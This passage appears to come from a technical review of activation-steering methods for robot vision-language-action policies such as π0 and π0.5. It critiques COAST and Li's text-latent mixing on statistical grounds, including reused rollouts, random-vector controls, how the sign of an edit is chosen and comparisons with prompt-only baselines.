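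Some of COAST's measured gain on LIBERO may be luck. The paper describes 15 rollouts per task for fitting and 30 others for testing. But the 43% success rate reported for the unmodified π0.5 equals its rate in the fitting rollouts (65 of 150), and all of π0.5's steered scores on the ten tasks are multiples of one fifteenth. If the same few rollouts were used to choose the settings and to score them, the best setting would look better than it is. Some results for matrices fitted on a different task can't be right as printed, such as a gain of 80 points on a task where π0.5 already succeeded 60% of the time.

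COAST also slows the model more than its added arithmetic would suggest. The paper estimates an overhead below 1% but measures 24%, about 31 milliseconds on top of 127. Adding a simple vector caused the same delay, so nearly all of it comes from the software that interrupts the model to make the edit.

### Mixing the text states of two tasks

Li steered π0 by changing the backbone's activations at the instruction's token positions. Li calls the average activations at these positions for a task its text latent, T. Adding T to runs with a blank prompt raised success from 28% or less to 94% on the Object suite, 82% on Goal and 81% on Spatial.

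Li then combined two tasks. π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put a bowl on top of a cabinet, but it usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li kept the new instruction and added a mixture of the two latents, which simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2r)·(T₁ − T₂).

Here r rises from 0 at the start to 1 after roughly the usual length of a task. The edit first pushes toward task 1 and away from task 2, shrinks to zero at the halfway point, and then reverses. It is therefore a single steering vector whose strength and sign follow a preset schedule. The schedule continues even if the robot is slow to grasp the cheese. Li had to shorten it by hand for a task in which the bottle stood close to the bowl.

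On 20 such combinations with ten runs each, steering raised π0's success rate from 9% to 83%. None of the other three VLAs, tested without steering, exceeded 21%. When Li left the new instruction blank and added only the mixture, π0 reached 25%, so the steering works together with the instruction.

Li also used the logit lens to decode the text latents into unreadable prompts. The layer 3 prompts for the Spatial suite consist mostly of repeated fragments such as "QSize" and an invisible character, with a few ordinary words. The prompt for taking a black bowl from the stove, for example, still contains "black" and "stove". π0 completed 68% of rollouts with the layer 3 prompts. The remaining ordinary words often name the place that distinguishes one task from the others, and π0 may need little more than that.

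In one of Li's tests with moved objects, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle stood elsewhere in the scene. Given the latent and word embeddings from a wine-bottle task, π0 picked up the juice. Across four tasks of this kind, it succeeded 85% of the time. The latent for "wine bottle" therefore seems to direct the arm to where the bottle stood in training, regardless of which object is there now.

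### What the methods need and what they preserve

| Method | What it needs | Where it acts | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller | Rollouts with labels for the property | All positions in π0.5's backbone | Activations with a reading already in the interval |
| CTRL-STEER, PID | A target and a live measurement | Ten feed-forward neurons in OpenVLA | The activations of all other neurons |
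| CTRL-STEER, learned | The same, plus a reward and training for each task | The same ten neurons | Task success, through the reward |
| COAST | Successful and failed rollouts of the task | One layer of the action expert | Directions that vary mainly in successes |
| Text-latent mixing | Demonstrations of two tasks that make up the new one | Instruction positions in π0's backbone | The image positions and the written instruction |

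Of these methods, only Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller stops intervening when the probe's reading is acceptable. It suits preferences that a person can label, such as how to hold a mug. COAST needs only the outcome of each attempt, not a description of the desired movement, but it can't be used to specify a particular grasp. Text-latent mixing needs no failures or rewards, but someone has to know which two tasks to combine.

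### What successful steering shows about the mechanism

If an edit along a probe's direction reliably changes how the robot grasps a mug, the direction affects the grasp, but this doesn't show that the policy normally chooses its grasp by computing what the probe's label describes. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy, and in the mug task only seven of those ended in a handle grasp. If the arm also approached from the left in most of those seven, the probe may have learned the direction of approach instead, and steering would still produce more handle grasps.

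Researchers can add a random vector of the same size as the steering vector to test whether the robot is merely responding to being disturbed. In tests by Makowski and colleagues and by Grant and colleagues, random vectors didn't produce the intended behaviour, so that behaviour depended on the steering vector's direction.

When success rate is the only measure, it is harder to show that chosen directions work better than random ones. The COAST paper tests this with random matrices that keep the weights of the real ones but apply them to random directions. On 26 MetaWorld tasks, π0.5 succeeded 58% of the time without steering, 80% with COAST's global version and 55% with the random matrices, so the choice of directions matters on average. But on ten of these tasks, which the paper also lists separately, the random matrices raised success from 36% to 61%, compared with 79% for COAST. On the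 hammer task, they raised it from 33% to 80%. The averages imply that on the other 16 tasks, the random matrices lowered success from about 72% to 51%.

Part of the gain may have occurred because low baselines measured on a few rollouts tend to rise when the test is repeated. A disturbance may also free a robot that would otherwise get stuck, while harming one that was doing well. Either way, more than half of COAST's gain on those ten tasks could have occurred even if COAST had found nothing about success.

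The sign of an edit is another check on the explanation behind it. Lei and colleagues train their classifier to recognise failing attempts, but they don't assume that pushing activations away from the failure side will improve the policy. They test one sign on the robot and, if success keeps falling as the strength grows, try the other. They note that a direction that separates two groups need not be one that causes the difference. Ahmed and colleagues' probes in π0.5's action expert, for example, had the wrong sign for steering. Choosing the sign by trial makes the method more useful but weakens it as evidence, because the explanation is no longer used to predict which way the robot should change.

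A prompt-only baseline tests whether editing activations achieves anything that changing the instruction can't. When Li switched π0's instruction from the first task's to the second's halfway through, it reached 69%, compared with 83% with the latents. Most of the improvement is therefore available without access to the model's internals, and the evidence that π0 can join two learned movements doesn't depend on the latents. In the coloured-chip trials of *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, naming the colour worked better than steering.

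An activation edit that outperforms a mid-task prompt on the original π0.5 may show only that the policy had not learned to switch tasks when its instruction changed. When *ReSteer* (2026) changed the instruction mid-task on a physical robot, π0.5 switched to the new task in only 7% of attempts. It switched in 33% after ordinary fine-tuning and in 73% after training aimed at this problem.

The COAST paper concludes more broadly that VLAs already contain the knowledge they need and the action expert fails to use it. However, COAST improved Diffusion Policy by a similar amount, and that policy has no vision-language backbone. The method also adds new information, because its matrices depend on which attempts at the task succeeded, so it is a form of training even though it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning on a similar number of rollouts made π0.5 worse, so COAST uses the data better,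 but this doesn't show that the knowledge was already in the model.

The researchers' best evidence for hidden ability comes from four MetaWorld tasks on which π0-FAST had failed all 16 attempts. With no successes to learn from, they only suppressed the directions that varied in the failures. The best settings gave success rates of 38%, 12%, 6% and 0%, or about six, two, one and zero successes in 16 attempts. They don't report results for suppressing random directions on these tasks.
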